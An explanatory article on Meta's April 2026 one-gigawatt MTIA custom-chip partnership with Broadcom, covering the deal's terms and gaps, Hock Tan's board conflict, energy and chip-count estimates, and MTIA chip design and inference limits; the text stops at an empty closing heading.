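# Meta's one-gigawatt commitment to custom AI chips with Broadcom

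## What did Meta and Broadcom agree in April 2026?

On 14 April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the American chip company Broadcom extended their partnership on MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), the AI chips that Meta runs in its own data centers. Broadcom will help Meta develop several more generations of the chips, and the first phase comes to more than one gigawatt (a billion watts) of electrical power. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026), companies measure large AI hardware orders by the electricity needed to run the chips because a count of chips would be less informative. Reuters' *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026) reports that the extended partnership lasts until 2029. Neither company disclosed the price of the deal.

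Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board at the time. On the same day, the companies announced that he would leave the board and advise Meta on its chips.

### The companies and the chips

Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls 60.8% of the shareholder votes, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Broadcom sells networking chips and helps large customers design their own processors, which it calls XPUs. Google has long relied on Broadcom for its tensor processing units, or TPUs. Eight days before the Meta deal, SiliconANGLE reported, the AI developer Anthropic had arranged with Broadcom and Google for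 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027.

An MTIA chip is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these operations at once. The best-known accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and which can run almost any kind of AI model. A custom chip is designed for the calculations one customer needs and can leave out much of the rest, which makes it smaller and cheaper to produce. However, the customer has to fund the design before the first chip exists, which makes sense only for a company that will use a great many, and the finished chip may suit older models better than current ones.

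How much that second risk matters depends on the work. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers by running it over data. Inference means running the trained model to produce an output, such as an answer, a ranking or a recommendation. Ranking and recommendation models, rather than chatbots, do much of Meta's inference, choosing which posts, videos and ads appear each time someone opens Instagram or Facebook. On the July call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the older ad system scored every possible ad individually. Meta has begun to replace this method with large language models. Ranking and recommendation are a natural first use for a custom chip because they recur in much the same form for billions of people every day. The Next Web reported in *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) that Meta's current custom chip, MTIA 300, already does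 this work across its apps.

Meta uses two accounting terms whenever it explains these purchases. Total cost of ownership is what hardware costs over its whole life, including purchase, power, cooling and upkeep. By that measure, a slower chip can be better than a faster one if it is cheap enough to buy and run. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases in instalments. In July 2026, Meta expected the year's total to be between $130 billion and $145 billion.

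### The wording of 14 April

Meta's announcement, *Meta Partners With Broadcom to Co-Develop Custom AI Silicon*, covers quantity in one sentence. Meta puts the "commitment" at more than one gigawatt and calls that amount "the first phase of a sustained, multi-gigawatt rollout".

The sentence does not specify who has committed to do what, and journalists interpreted it differently. SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta was committing to an initial deployment. Bloomberg Law, in *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026), wrote of a commitment to develop chips that will provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. These commitments differ because a company can pay for a design and then order very few chips. The two chief executives both described a deployment. Zuckerberg spoke of rolling out "more than 1GW of our custom silicon to start", and Tan of "this initial MTIA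 deployment". The most natural reading is therefore that Meta has committed to install more than a gigawatt of MTIA hardware that it develops with Broadcom. Neither man said whether Meta would have to pay if it changed its plans.

The second half of the sentence is much weaker. Zuckerberg expects "multiple gigawatts over time", which could mean two or ten, and he gives no date.

Meta's announcement does not mention 2029. Reuters and The Next Web both reported the year in connection with the partnership as a whole. It marks how long the companies expect to work together and sets no deadline for the first gigawatt. The nearest thing to a timetable is a forecast of Broadcom's own sales that Tan gave on the company's March earnings call, a month before the announcement. Analysts had suggested that Meta was struggling to bring out its latest chip, and Tan told investors that the MTIA roadmap was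 "alive and well". He said Broadcom was already shipping and, with the next generation of XPUs, would scale to multiple gigawatts "in 2027 and beyond".

Meta also wrote of "multiple generations" of chips. It had said in March that it was developing and deploying four new ones within two years. The agreement covers chips that were still in development when the companies announced it, including what Broadcom described as the first custom AI chips made with a 2-nanometer process.

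Broadcom's part covers chip design, advanced packaging and networking, but not fabrication of the silicon. Design means turning Meta's idea of what the chip should compute into a layout that a factory can produce. Packaging means joining several pieces of silicon, including memory, into one working unit. Networking means the Ethernet equipment that carries data between the machines in a cluster. It gives Broadcom a second source of income from the rollout, because every additional rack of accelerators needs links to the others.

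Meta's text does not make the arrangement exclusive. Meta describes a "portfolio approach" in which it uses whichever accelerator suits each kind of work, and it had already committed to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and millions of Nvidia's chips. Broadcom is also not its only partner for custom chips. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cited industry sources who expected Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain Meta's key partners, with Arm also involved and MediaTek as a partner in Taiwan.

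### From commitment to working chips

The one-gigawatt commitment covers computing power that Meta will install, not what it already has. In April 2026 Meta was already using MTIA chips for ranking and recommendation, but it did not give their capacity in gigawatts. Everything beyond the first phase is a plan, which Meta could shrink without breaking any promise it made in public on 14 April.

Before the commitment becomes working capacity, engineers have to finish the design, a factory has to make the silicon, and someone has to package it, test it, mount it in servers and connect those servers in a building with enough power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, relayed a Reuters report from July that Meta planned to put one of its MTIA chips into production in September. Production of that chip would therefore start five months after the April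 announcement, and installation would come later.

Meta ended its announcement by warning that readers "should not rely on" its forward-looking statements "as predictions of future events." American companies routinely add such warnings to limit their liability when a forecast fails, so this one doesn't suggest that Meta doubts MTIA, though it does weaken any legal claim based on terms like "multi-gigawatt".

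### What the companies did not disclose

Several terms that a buyer and a seller would normally settle are missing from the public account:

- The price. Bloomberg called the partnership "multibillion-dollar", and a person familiar with it expected a sustained rollout worth billions. For AI hardware on this scale, that narrows the range very little.
- Delivery dates, for the first gigawatt or for anything after it.
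- The number of chips, and how the gigawatt divides among the generations. Each generation can draw a different amount of power and do a different amount of work with it, so without the split nobody outside can turn the gigawatt into a quantity of computing.
- The consequences if Meta takes less than a gigawatt or Broadcom delivers late. A contract with a minimum payment binds Meta far more tightly than one that lets it cancel orders at short notice, and the word "commitment" fits both.
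- What the gigawatt includes. It might refer to the accelerators alone, or also to the servers, switches and cooling around them. Nor is it clear whether the MTIA 300 chips already in service count toward it.

Meta's securities filings provide few of these missing details. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, Meta reported $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments as of 31 March. Most of the money was for rented cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centers and consumer hardware. Meta added that multi-year infrastructure contracts made in April 2026 had raised the total by about $24 billion.

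The timing of the $24 billion increase fits the Broadcom deal, but Meta did not name the suppliers. It had also been signing contracts that year to rent computing capacity from firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and such contracts could account for the whole increase. The $24 billion is at best a rough upper limit on what the Broadcom deal added to Meta's fixed obligations in April, and only if the two companies signed that month. If they signed in March, any fixed obligation would be included in the larger figure. If Meta can cancel its orders, the deal may not appear in either figure. A later total of $349.31 billion, which BTW Media reported, is also broken down by category.

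Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, according to the proxy statement. The sum covers design, development and engineering services, as well as components that Meta bought directly or through others. Broadcom sells Meta other things besides MTIA, so the sum is not the price of MTIA alone. Mobile World Live's *Meta Platforms adds Broadcom CEO to board* put the 2023 total at nearly $500 million, and Fintool's *Hock Tan*, a profile that draws on the previous year's proxy statement, gives about $987 million, evidently for 2024. Payments more than quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, before the April 2026 agreement could have affected them.

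### Hock Tan's move from director to adviser

The $2.3 billion figure is public only because Tan was a Meta director. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which one of its directors has a material interest, and Tan had one as Broadcom's chief executive.

Meta (2024) announced Tan's appointment to its board in February 2024, when Broadcom was already its main partner on custom chips. The appointment created a conflict of interest. A Meta director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who want low chip prices and a free choice among suppliers. Tan, as Broadcom's chief executive, owes the same loyalty to Broadcom, which wants high prices and a customer that stays. A director may also see Meta's confidential plans, including those involving Broadcom's competitors. Meta paid Tan $543,272 in 2025, mostly in stock, which is small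 compared with the sums at stake for Broadcom.

Meta's rules barred directors from entering into such a transaction with the company unless the board's audit and privacy committee consented. Tan sat on that committee, so he had to either withdraw from the review or leave it to the compensation, nominating and governance committee. The audit and privacy committee had three members that spring, so his withdrawal would have left two. Meta did not state in its passage on Broadcom which option it used for the April agreement. The board reviewed Tan's position and concluded that the dealings with Broadcom did not interfere with his independent judgment.

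That conclusion was becoming harder to sustain because Meta's payments to Broadcom could exceed a Nasdaq limit. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, a director does not count as independent if he is an executive of a firm that gets more than 5% of its revenue from the company, and only independent directors may sit on the audit committee. Broadcom's revenue was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the limit was about $3.2 billion, and Meta's $2.3 billion in payments was below it. The limit rises with Broadcom's sales, but a rollout of several gigawatts could well have pushed the payments above it.

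Meta gave a less specific reason for Tan's departure from its board, "the scale of this expanded partnership". Tom's Hardware, in *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029*, read the departure as a likely attempt to avoid a conflict of interest, which seems right for later decisions. But Tan was a director while the two companies worked out this deal, and he stayed on for six weeks after they announced it, until the annual meeting of 27 May. Shareholders elected the twelve remaining directors at that meeting, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

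The advisory role removes the most legally important part of the conflict, but not the commercial interest. Tan no longer votes on Meta's business, sits on the committee that reviews deals with insiders, or has a general right to see what directors see. However, Tan will advise on Meta's custom chip roadmap and, in Meta's words, "help shape the future of our infrastructure investments". That roadmap determines how much Meta buys from Broadcom and how much from Nvidia, AMD or MediaTek. Li told investors in July that one purpose of Meta's own chips is "supply chain leverage", and Tan's company is one of the suppliers.

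In defense of Tan's advisory role, suppliers often advise customers on future products, a chip partner can hardly do its job otherwise, and everyone at Meta knows whom Tan works for. Meta's managers and board still make the decisions. How reassuring this is depends on whether Meta pays Tan for the advice, how long the role lasts, and whether he sees what competing suppliers offer. Meta's announcement left out these terms.

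The change will also leave outsiders with less information. Tan was a director for part of 2026, so Meta's next proxy statement should still include what it paid Broadcom that year. After that, the disclosure rule will no longer apply to him, and Meta can stop publishing the figure just as the larger deliveries are due to begin.

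## How much is one gigawatt of AI chips?

Neither the price nor the number of chips is public, so the gigawatt is the only figure that shows the size of the deal. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment uses energy. It equals the power of a million 1,000-watt heaters. One of those heaters running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit of energy on electricity bills. Equipment that drew a full gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

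A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, which would add about a third to Meta's 2025 electricity consumption. The company used 18.4 TWh in 2024, offices included, according to its *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026) reports a 35% rise in 2025, which brings the total to roughly 25 TWh. Prineville in Oregon, which used the most electricity of Meta's own data-center sites in 2024, drew about 0.2 gigawatts on average, so the first phase is equivalent to about five Prinevilles. The United States generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record* (2026), so a gigawatt running all year would use only 0.2% of that.

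### Why companies order chips by the gigawatt

The number of chips in an order is a poor guide to its size because chips differ so much in the power they need. Zuhair's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* lists a maximum of 800 watts for the MTIA 300 and 1,700 watts for the planned MTIA 500, so 100,000 chips could need 80 or 170 megawatts, depending on the model.

Data-center operators also have to arrange power long before the chips arrive. The grid connection, transformers and cooling plant each have a limit in watts, which determines how many accelerators a building can hold, whoever makes them. New supply is slow to come. Clancy reported that two Meta executives responsible for data centers and sustainability said clean-energy projects had stalled because of long queues for grid connections and permits.

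### The comparison with 750,000 homes

Reuters described the commitment as computing capacity "enough to power roughly 750,000 U.S. homes", meaning that the chips need about as much power as that many homes. The Next Web repeated the figure, but neither Meta nor Broadcom made the comparison in its announcement.

One gigawatt divided among the 750,000 homes Reuters reported is 1.33 kilowatts each, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American home uses less. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *2024 Average Monthly Bill* lists average utility sales of 863 kilowatt-hours a month per residential customer, which is 10,356 a year, or 1.18 kilowatts on average. At that rate, a gigawatt equals the average use of about 846,000 homes, 13% more than Reuters reported.

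Part of the gap may come from the choice of data:

- Year. In 2022 the average was 10,791 kilowatt-hours, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024), which gives 812,000 homes. Residential sales rose by 2.2% in 2025, Enerdata reported. Even if the number of customers did not grow at all, the average for 2025 would be only about 10,600, which gives 828,000.
- Rooftop solar. Homes with solar panels buy less electricity than they use, as EIA points out. Residential panels generated about 58 TWh in 2024, against 1,490 TWh of residential sales. Adding all of it would raise the average by about 4% and bring the 2024 figure down to 814,000 homes.

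The increase for 2025 and the solar correction together bring the estimate to about 800,000 homes. The figure of 750,000 is therefore somewhat low, which makes the gigawatt seem smaller than it is, but it is close enough for a news story.

Location makes a much bigger difference. A gigawatt matches the electricity use of about 607,000 homes in Louisiana, where the average home buys more electricity than in any other state, and 1.45 million homes in California.

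The comparison with homes works for a year's energy, but not for the load on the grid at a particular hour. Home electricity use varies by season. The average customer bought 3,184 kilowatt-hours from July to September 2024, according to EIA, but only 2,333 from October to December. A gigawatt would have matched the use of about 693,000 homes in the first period and 946,000 in the second. Home use varies even more within a day, because air conditioners and ovens run together on a hot evening and most of the house is idle before dawn. A data center's demand is nearly constant by comparison, because its owner wants such expensive machines busy day and night. A utility that serves a gigawatt of AI chips therefore has to supply almost the whole gigawatt at four in the morning and on the hottest evening of the year, when demand from other customers is also high.

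8.76 TWh a year is a ceiling, because a nearly constant load can still be below the maximum. If the chips and the equipment around them were rated at one gigawatt in total and averaged 80% of that, they would use about 7 TWh a year.

### Accelerators, equipment or the whole site

Meta did not specify what the gigawatt includes. It could be the power used by the accelerators alone, by all the computing equipment, or by the whole site including cooling. Zuckerberg's phrase "of our custom silicon", if he meant it literally, suggests the accelerators alone, but SiliconANGLE's explanation of the unit suggests that it includes more.

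Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power used by a whole site divided by the power used by its computing equipment. According to IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness*, a value of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to computing, storage and networking, with none for cooling, lighting or the site's own power systems. Meta reported an average of 1.08 for 2024, down from 1.10 in 2020. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives 1.09 for the company's large data centers in 2024.

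At Meta's average power usage effectiveness of 1.08, a site needs 1.08 gigawatts to run one gigawatt of computing equipment, and a one-gigawatt site can run about 926 megawatts of equipment. Confusing site power with equipment power therefore changes the result by only 8%. Meta's value is averaged over a year and many buildings, and it predates the MTIA 400. A hall full of the newer chips could have a higher or lower value, but only a far higher one would change the result much.

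The gap between the accelerators and the rest of the computing equipment is probably much wider. An accelerator needs storage, ordinary processors to feed it data, and switches to link it to other machines. Servers also lose some electricity as heat when they convert the building's alternating current into the direct current that chips need. PUE doesn't capture this loss, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?*. All power that enters a server counts as equipment power, whether or not it reaches a chip. A data center can therefore have an excellent PUE and still deliver much less than a gigawatt to its accelerators.

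### An estimate of the number of chips

Converting a gigawatt into a number of chips requires knowing how much power a single accelerator module uses and how much everything else on the site adds to that. Zuhair gives design maximums of 1,200 watts for the MTIA 400 module and 1,700 watts for the MTIA 500. He gives no power figure for a complete rack of either chip, so the power used by everything else has to be an assumption.

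If the whole site needs 1.5 to 2 times the power of its accelerator modules and has a PUE of 1.08, servers and network add 39 to 85 watts for every 100 watts the modules use. Measurements from a working MTIA rack could show that either end of this range is wrong.

At 1.5 times, each MTIA 400 uses 1,800 watts of the site's supply, so a billion watts can power about 560,000 chips. At 2 times, each uses 2,400 watts, and the total falls to about 420,000. The same calculation gives 290,000 to 390,000 chips for the MTIA 500. The table repeats it for each meaning of the gigawatt. All the chip counts are estimates.

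| What the gigawatt covers | Power the site needs | MTIA 400 chips | MTIA 500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator modules alone | 1.5–2 GW | 830,000 | 590,000 |
| All computing equipment | 1.08 GW | 450,000–600,000 | 320,000–420,000 |
| Whole site, including cooling | 1 GW | 420,000–560,000 | 290,000–390,000 |

If Zuckerberg meant the phrase literally, Meta would install up to twice as many chips as under the whole-site reading, and would need up to twice as much electricity for them. The whole-site reading is the more cautious basis for an estimate, and corresponds to between 5,800 and 7,700 groups of 72 MTIA 400 chips. Meta links the 72 chips in each group to work as one machine.

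The first phase may well include more than one generation of chip. If the MTIA 400 and the MTIA 500 each took half of the site's power, Meta would install about 355,000 to 475,000 chips. Including earlier chips would raise the total, because each uses less power.

The number of chips also depends on how Meta runs the equipment. Chips seldom all draw their maximum power at once, so an operator can install more of them than their ratings allow if it plans for average power use and limits the chips when use gets too high. An operator that keeps power in reserve for breakdowns will install fewer.

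### Why equal gigawatts are not equal computing

A gigawatt of one chip can provide several times as much computing as a gigawatt of another. The MTIA 400 draws 50% more power than the MTIA 300, but its peak speed is five times as high in arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that many AI models use. This makes it 3.3 times as fast per watt of module power. If the MTIA 300 chips already in service count toward the commitment, each megawatt they use would provide less than a third of the peak computing that MTIA 400 chips could provide.

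Chip counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a purchase look smaller than it is. A gigawatt holds about 30% fewer MTIA 500 chips than MTIA 400 chips, but by the specifications that Zuhair lists, the MTIA 500 chips would have 18% more peak 8-bit computing power in total.

Arithmetic speed is also only one way to measure a chip. The MTIA 400 and the planned MTIA 450 do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic per watt, but the MTIA 450 can move about 70% more data per watt between its memory and its processor. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip rereads large parts of the model from memory for each new piece of text, and the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. For that work, a gigawatt of the MTIA 450 should be worth considerably more than a gigawatt of the MTIA 400. For work limited by arithmetic, the two would be about equal, unless the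 model can use 4-bit numbers, in which case the MTIA 450 does 50% more per watt.

All these ratios compare peak speeds and maximum power, and they hold only if the equipment around each chip adds power in the same proportion. In practice, software may use one chip well and another badly, and a chip still draws power while it waits for other chips. Two one-gigawatt installations with identical hardware could do quite different amounts of useful work, depending on the engineers who run them.

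This limits what anyone can conclude from the other orders of 2026. Meta has committed to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, about six times the power of its first phase with Broadcom if both companies count the same equipment. The AMD order could provide much more or much less than six times the computing, depending on which chips AMD delivers and what Meta runs on them. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs. A fair comparison would require running the same model on each kind of chip and measuring both the output and the electricity used at the wall.

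## Which chips will fill the gigawatt, and how do they work?

Meta has not published how the first gigawatt divides among its chips, but its March roadmap, *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), lists only a few candidates. The MTIA 300 was already in production by then, and the MTIA 400 had finished laboratory tests and was on its way to the data centers. Meta scheduled mass deployment of the MTIA 450 for early 2027 and of the MTIA 500 for sometime that year. Those dates fit Tan's sales forecast, so the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 will probably supply most of the first phase.

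### From recommendations to generated text

The family began with much smaller chips for ranking and recommendation. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the MTIA 100, then called MTIA 1, as experimental. It drew at most 35 watts. Its successor, the MTIA 200 (then MTIA 2i), draws up to 85 watts and does about three and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

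Both use LPDDR, the kind of memory found in phones and laptops. On the MTIA 200 it delivers 205 gigabytes a second, which is slow for an accelerator. To compensate, the chip has 256 megabytes of SRAM, which is built into the silicon and is 13 times faster. This combination suits recommendation models because about 90% of their size is embeddings, long tables with a row of numbers for each post, page or other item. A single request needs only a few rows, so the chip doesn't have to read most of the model to answer it.

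For the MTIA 300, Meta switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The chip already does ranking and recommendation in Meta's apps, but it is mainly for training ranking and recommendation models. Meta had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in service for inference by March, and most of them must have been older chips.

Demand for generative AI then changed Meta's plan. Meta designed the MTIA 400 for general use and optimized the 450 and 500 for inference with generative models, such as those behind chatbots. Meta says all three can handle any of its AI work, but it expects to use them mainly for generative inference. Zuhair reproduced the specifications below from the March roadmap. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second.

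| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training ranking and recommendation models | General | Generative inference | Generative inference |
| Maximum module power | 800 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,700 W |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384–512 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.1 TB/s | 9.2 TB/s | 18.4 TB/s | 27.6 TB/s |
| 16-bit speed (BF16) | 0.6 petaflops | 3 petaflops | 3.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops |
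| 8-bit speed (FP8/MX8) | 1.2 petaflops | 6 petaflops | 7 petaflops | 10 petaflops |
| 4-bit speed (MX4) | None listed | 12 petaflops | 21 petaflops | 30 petaflops |
| Status or date in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished | Early 2027 | 2027 |

Meta gave slightly different figures in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts the MTIA 400's memory bandwidth at 9.4 terabytes a second, about 2% above the 9.2 given in March. The site's reporter took notes live and warned of typing errors, but 9.4 is probably what Meta presented, because Meta also said in the talk that the chip has 46 times the memory bandwidth of the MTIA 200, which matches 9.4 better than 9.2. A difference over the MTIA 500 could matter more. In the March table, 72 of the chips are linked into one machine, while ServeTheHome's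 notes suggest that Meta now wants larger groups.

The dates had not changed by September. Meta was then testing the MTIA 450 under the name Arke, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). Astrid is presumably the MTIA 500.

### Inside the MTIA 400

The basic unit of the chip is the processing element, a tiny computer with its own fast memory. Each one contains:

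- Two small general-purpose cores, which run the program and send commands to the other units. They use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.
- A dot product engine, which multiplies tables of numbers.
- A reduction engine, which adds up partial results and passes them to neighboring elements.
- A special function unit for operations other than multiplying tables, such as exponentials and conversions between number formats. On the MTIA 400 it can also collect 64 scattered values in one clock cycle.
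- A DMA (direct memory access) engine, which moves data in and out of the local memory while the cores do something else.

Coburn and colleagues describe how these units work together on the MTIA 200, and Meta refers readers to their paper for the newer chips. To multiply two tables, the DMA engine copies a piece of each into local memory. The dot product engine holds one piece and streams the other past it, multiplying as it goes. The reduction engine adds the products to the running total, then sends the result to a neighbor or on for further calculation. Each unit starts as soon as its inputs are ready, so the DMA engine can fetch the next piece while the dot product engine is multiplying.

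The MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, small pieces of silicon that share a package with several others. Each has 48 processing elements in an 8-by-6 grid, plus a spare row. Large chips often have manufacturing defects, and the spare elements let Meta use a chiplet even if one element is faulty.

The two grids give the chip 96 working elements, only a third more than the 72 on the MTIA 300. Most of its fivefold gain in 8-bit speed therefore comes from each element doing nearly four times as much work. ServeTheHome's notes suggest that each dot product engine has a denser array of multipliers.

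Eight stacks of HBM sit along the sides of the compute chiplets. Another chiplet connects the package to the server's ordinary processor, and two more handle networking. Because the parts are separate, Meta can upgrade one without redesigning the rest and choose the manufacturing process that suits each. The MTIA 300's compute chiplet is made with a 3-nanometer process, and its input/output chiplets with an older 5-nanometer one. Meta says this modular approach lets it release a new chip about every six months. The MTIA 500 will have four smaller compute chiplets in a square.

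### How the chips work together

Engineers divide a large model among several accelerators, so each chip has only part of every result and the chips must repeatedly combine these parts. In an all-reduce, one of the most common exchanges, every chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. On a GPU, the circuits that do the model's arithmetic usually also handle these exchanges, so the two jobs slow each other down.

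Meta gave the MTIA 300 dedicated hardware for communication. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 message engines that run an exchange without help from the processing elements. Before an exchange starts, the server's CPU writes out every step, including which steps must wait for others. A control core on the accelerator then passes the work to the message engines. Inside each engine, a small core works through the steps and a network interface sends each request to the right port. Separate blocks next to the memory add incoming numbers to those already there. Together, these blocks can handle 2.8 terabytes a second, more than twice what the network can deliver, so the additions do not slow the traffic.

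Meta (2026) reported in August that running such exchanges alongside large multiplications on the MTIA 300 slowed the arithmetic by less than 0.5%, whereas GPUs can lose over 20%. For a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 MTIA 300 accelerators, total communication time was 3.9 times shorter than on what Meta called an equivalent GPU cluster. Training speeds up by less than that, because communication is only part of the work. The MTIA 400 has an upgraded version of the same engines, but it will mainly run generative inference, in which messages are smaller and more frequent and the delay before each one matters more.

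Meta puts four MTIA 400 chips in a tray, and 18 trays form a linked group of 72 chips, known as a scale-up domain. Each chip can send 1.2 terabytes a second to others in its group but only 100 gigabytes a second beyond it. This twelvefold difference gives engineers good reason to keep a model inside one group. A very large model can fit, since the 72 chips have 20.7 terabytes of HBM in total. The MTIA 300 works in groups of 16.

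The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all use the same chassis, rack and network, so Meta can install a newer chip in a space it planned for an older one if the power supply and cooling are sufficient. At their maximum, 72 MTIA 400 modules draw 86 kilowatts and 72 MTIA 500 modules draw 122 kilowatts. Meta can put MTIA 400 racks in older buildings that have no liquid cooling of their own, because liquid cools the chips and air cools the liquid.

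### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to reread the model's weights, its internal numbers, from HBM because they are far too large to fit in SRAM. The chip doesn't have to do this with a recommendation model's embeddings, because each request uses so few of them.

If a model reads 50 gigabytes of weights per token, one MTIA 400, which can read 9,200 gigabytes a second, can generate at most 184 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. The MTIA 450 has twice the bandwidth, which raises the limit to 368 tokens a second. The limit on the MTIA 500 is 552.

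The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. If each weight occupies one byte, 50 gigabytes hold 50 billion weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 100 billion operations. At its peak 8-bit speed, the MTIA 400 would finish them in 17 microseconds. Reading the weights takes about 5,400 microseconds, so the multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time.

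Engineers use that idle time by batching, or serving several users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. If weights were all it had to read, 100 users could each get 184 tokens a second, for a total of 18,400. The total would keep rising until about 326 users, when the arithmetic would take as long as the reading.

However, the chip also has to remember each conversation. It stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in HBM, in what engineers call a key-value cache, and reads them back for each new token. Users cannot share this cost as they share the weights, because every conversation is different. Suppose each cache takes up one gigabyte. These are the ceilings for one MTIA 400:

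| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 60 GB | 153 | 1,530 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 92 | 4,600 |
| 238 | 288 GB | 32 | 7,600 |

The memory is full at 238 users. The chip then produces about 42 times as much text as it does for one user, but each user's text arrives at less than a fifth of the speed. The arithmetic on the weights would still need only about 4 of the 31 milliseconds that each step takes. Batching lets all the users share each read of the weights, and most of the memory traffic now comes from reading their conversations.

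When the memory is full, the time the chip needs to read its entire HBM once sets the ceiling, regardless of the size of the model or the caches. Each step takes 31 milliseconds on the MTIA 400 and 16 on the MTIA 450. The two chips have the same memory capacity, so the MTIA 450 could hold the same 238 conversations, and it could serve each one twice as fast. An MTIA 500 with 512 gigabytes could hold 462 conversations and serve each at up to 54 tokens a second.

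Real services differ from this calculation in several ways. When a user sends a long document, the chip can process many of its tokens together. It uses each weight it reads for all of them, so arithmetic speed usually becomes the limit. Meta runs language models on MTIA with vLLM, an open-source program that can process prompts and generate replies on different machines, and can add a new request to a batch as soon as an earlier one finishes. Many language models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The chip therefore reads fewer weights for a single user, but in a large batch it reads much more of the model because different users need different weights.

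Splitting a model over several chips raises the maximum speed for a single user, since each chip reads only its share. Eight MTIA 400 chips could read the 50 gigabytes in 0.68 milliseconds, fast enough for about 1,470 tokens a second. But the chips would also have to exchange results. Bland and colleagues report delays of less than 6 microseconds per exchange on the MTIA 300's fastest paths. If the model had 80 layers and needed two exchanges per layer, exchanges of 6 microseconds each would add 0.96 milliseconds per token, more than the reading takes. Unless the chips could read and exchange results at the same time, the maximum would fall to about 610 tokens a second.

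### Low-precision numbers and the 25-fold claim

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data a chip has to read, and chips can do more operations per second on lower-precision numbers. But using fewer bits can reduce accuracy. Four bits allow only 16 combinations, too few to cover both the large and the tiny numbers in a model. The MX (microscaling) formats address this by storing one shared scale for each block of numbers.

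Suppose a block contains the weights 0.0061, 0.0115 and −0.0240, and its scale is 1/256. Dividing by the scale gives 1.56, 2.94 and −6.14. The closest values in the standard 4-bit format are 1.5, 3 and −6, so the chip stores those. Multiplying them by the scale gives 0.0059, 0.0117 and −0.0234, each within 5% of the original. A weight of 0.0005 in the same block would round to zero. Such errors can make a model's answers worse, so engineers have to test each model before using the format.

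According to ServeTheHome, the MTIA 400 supports MX4, MX8 and a variant for training in which each 16-by-16 block of 8-bit numbers shares a scale. In the 50-gigabyte example, converting the weights from 8 to 4 bits would raise the MTIA 400's maximum speed for one user from 184 to about 350 tokens a second, allowing for the space the scales take up.

Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in computing speed from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500. That figure compares the MTIA 500's 4-bit speed, 30 petaflops, with the MTIA 300's 8-bit speed, 1.2 petaflops. Meta names both formats next to the claim, but the figure is misleading without them. When both chips use the same format, either 8-bit or 16-bit, the increase is 8.3-fold. The remaining factor of three comes from the switch to 4-bit arithmetic.

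The figure of 25 is reasonable for a model that works well in 4 bits, because the MTIA 300, for which Meta lists no 4-bit speed, would presumably have to run that model in 8 bits. Many of Meta's models may not work well in 4 bits. On the MTIA 200, Coburn and colleagues found it hard to use even 8-bit arithmetic effectively in production, and 8-bit weights were not widely used in Meta's recommendation models. For generating text, the 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth is more informative than either figure.

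### What each generation gets from the same gigawatt

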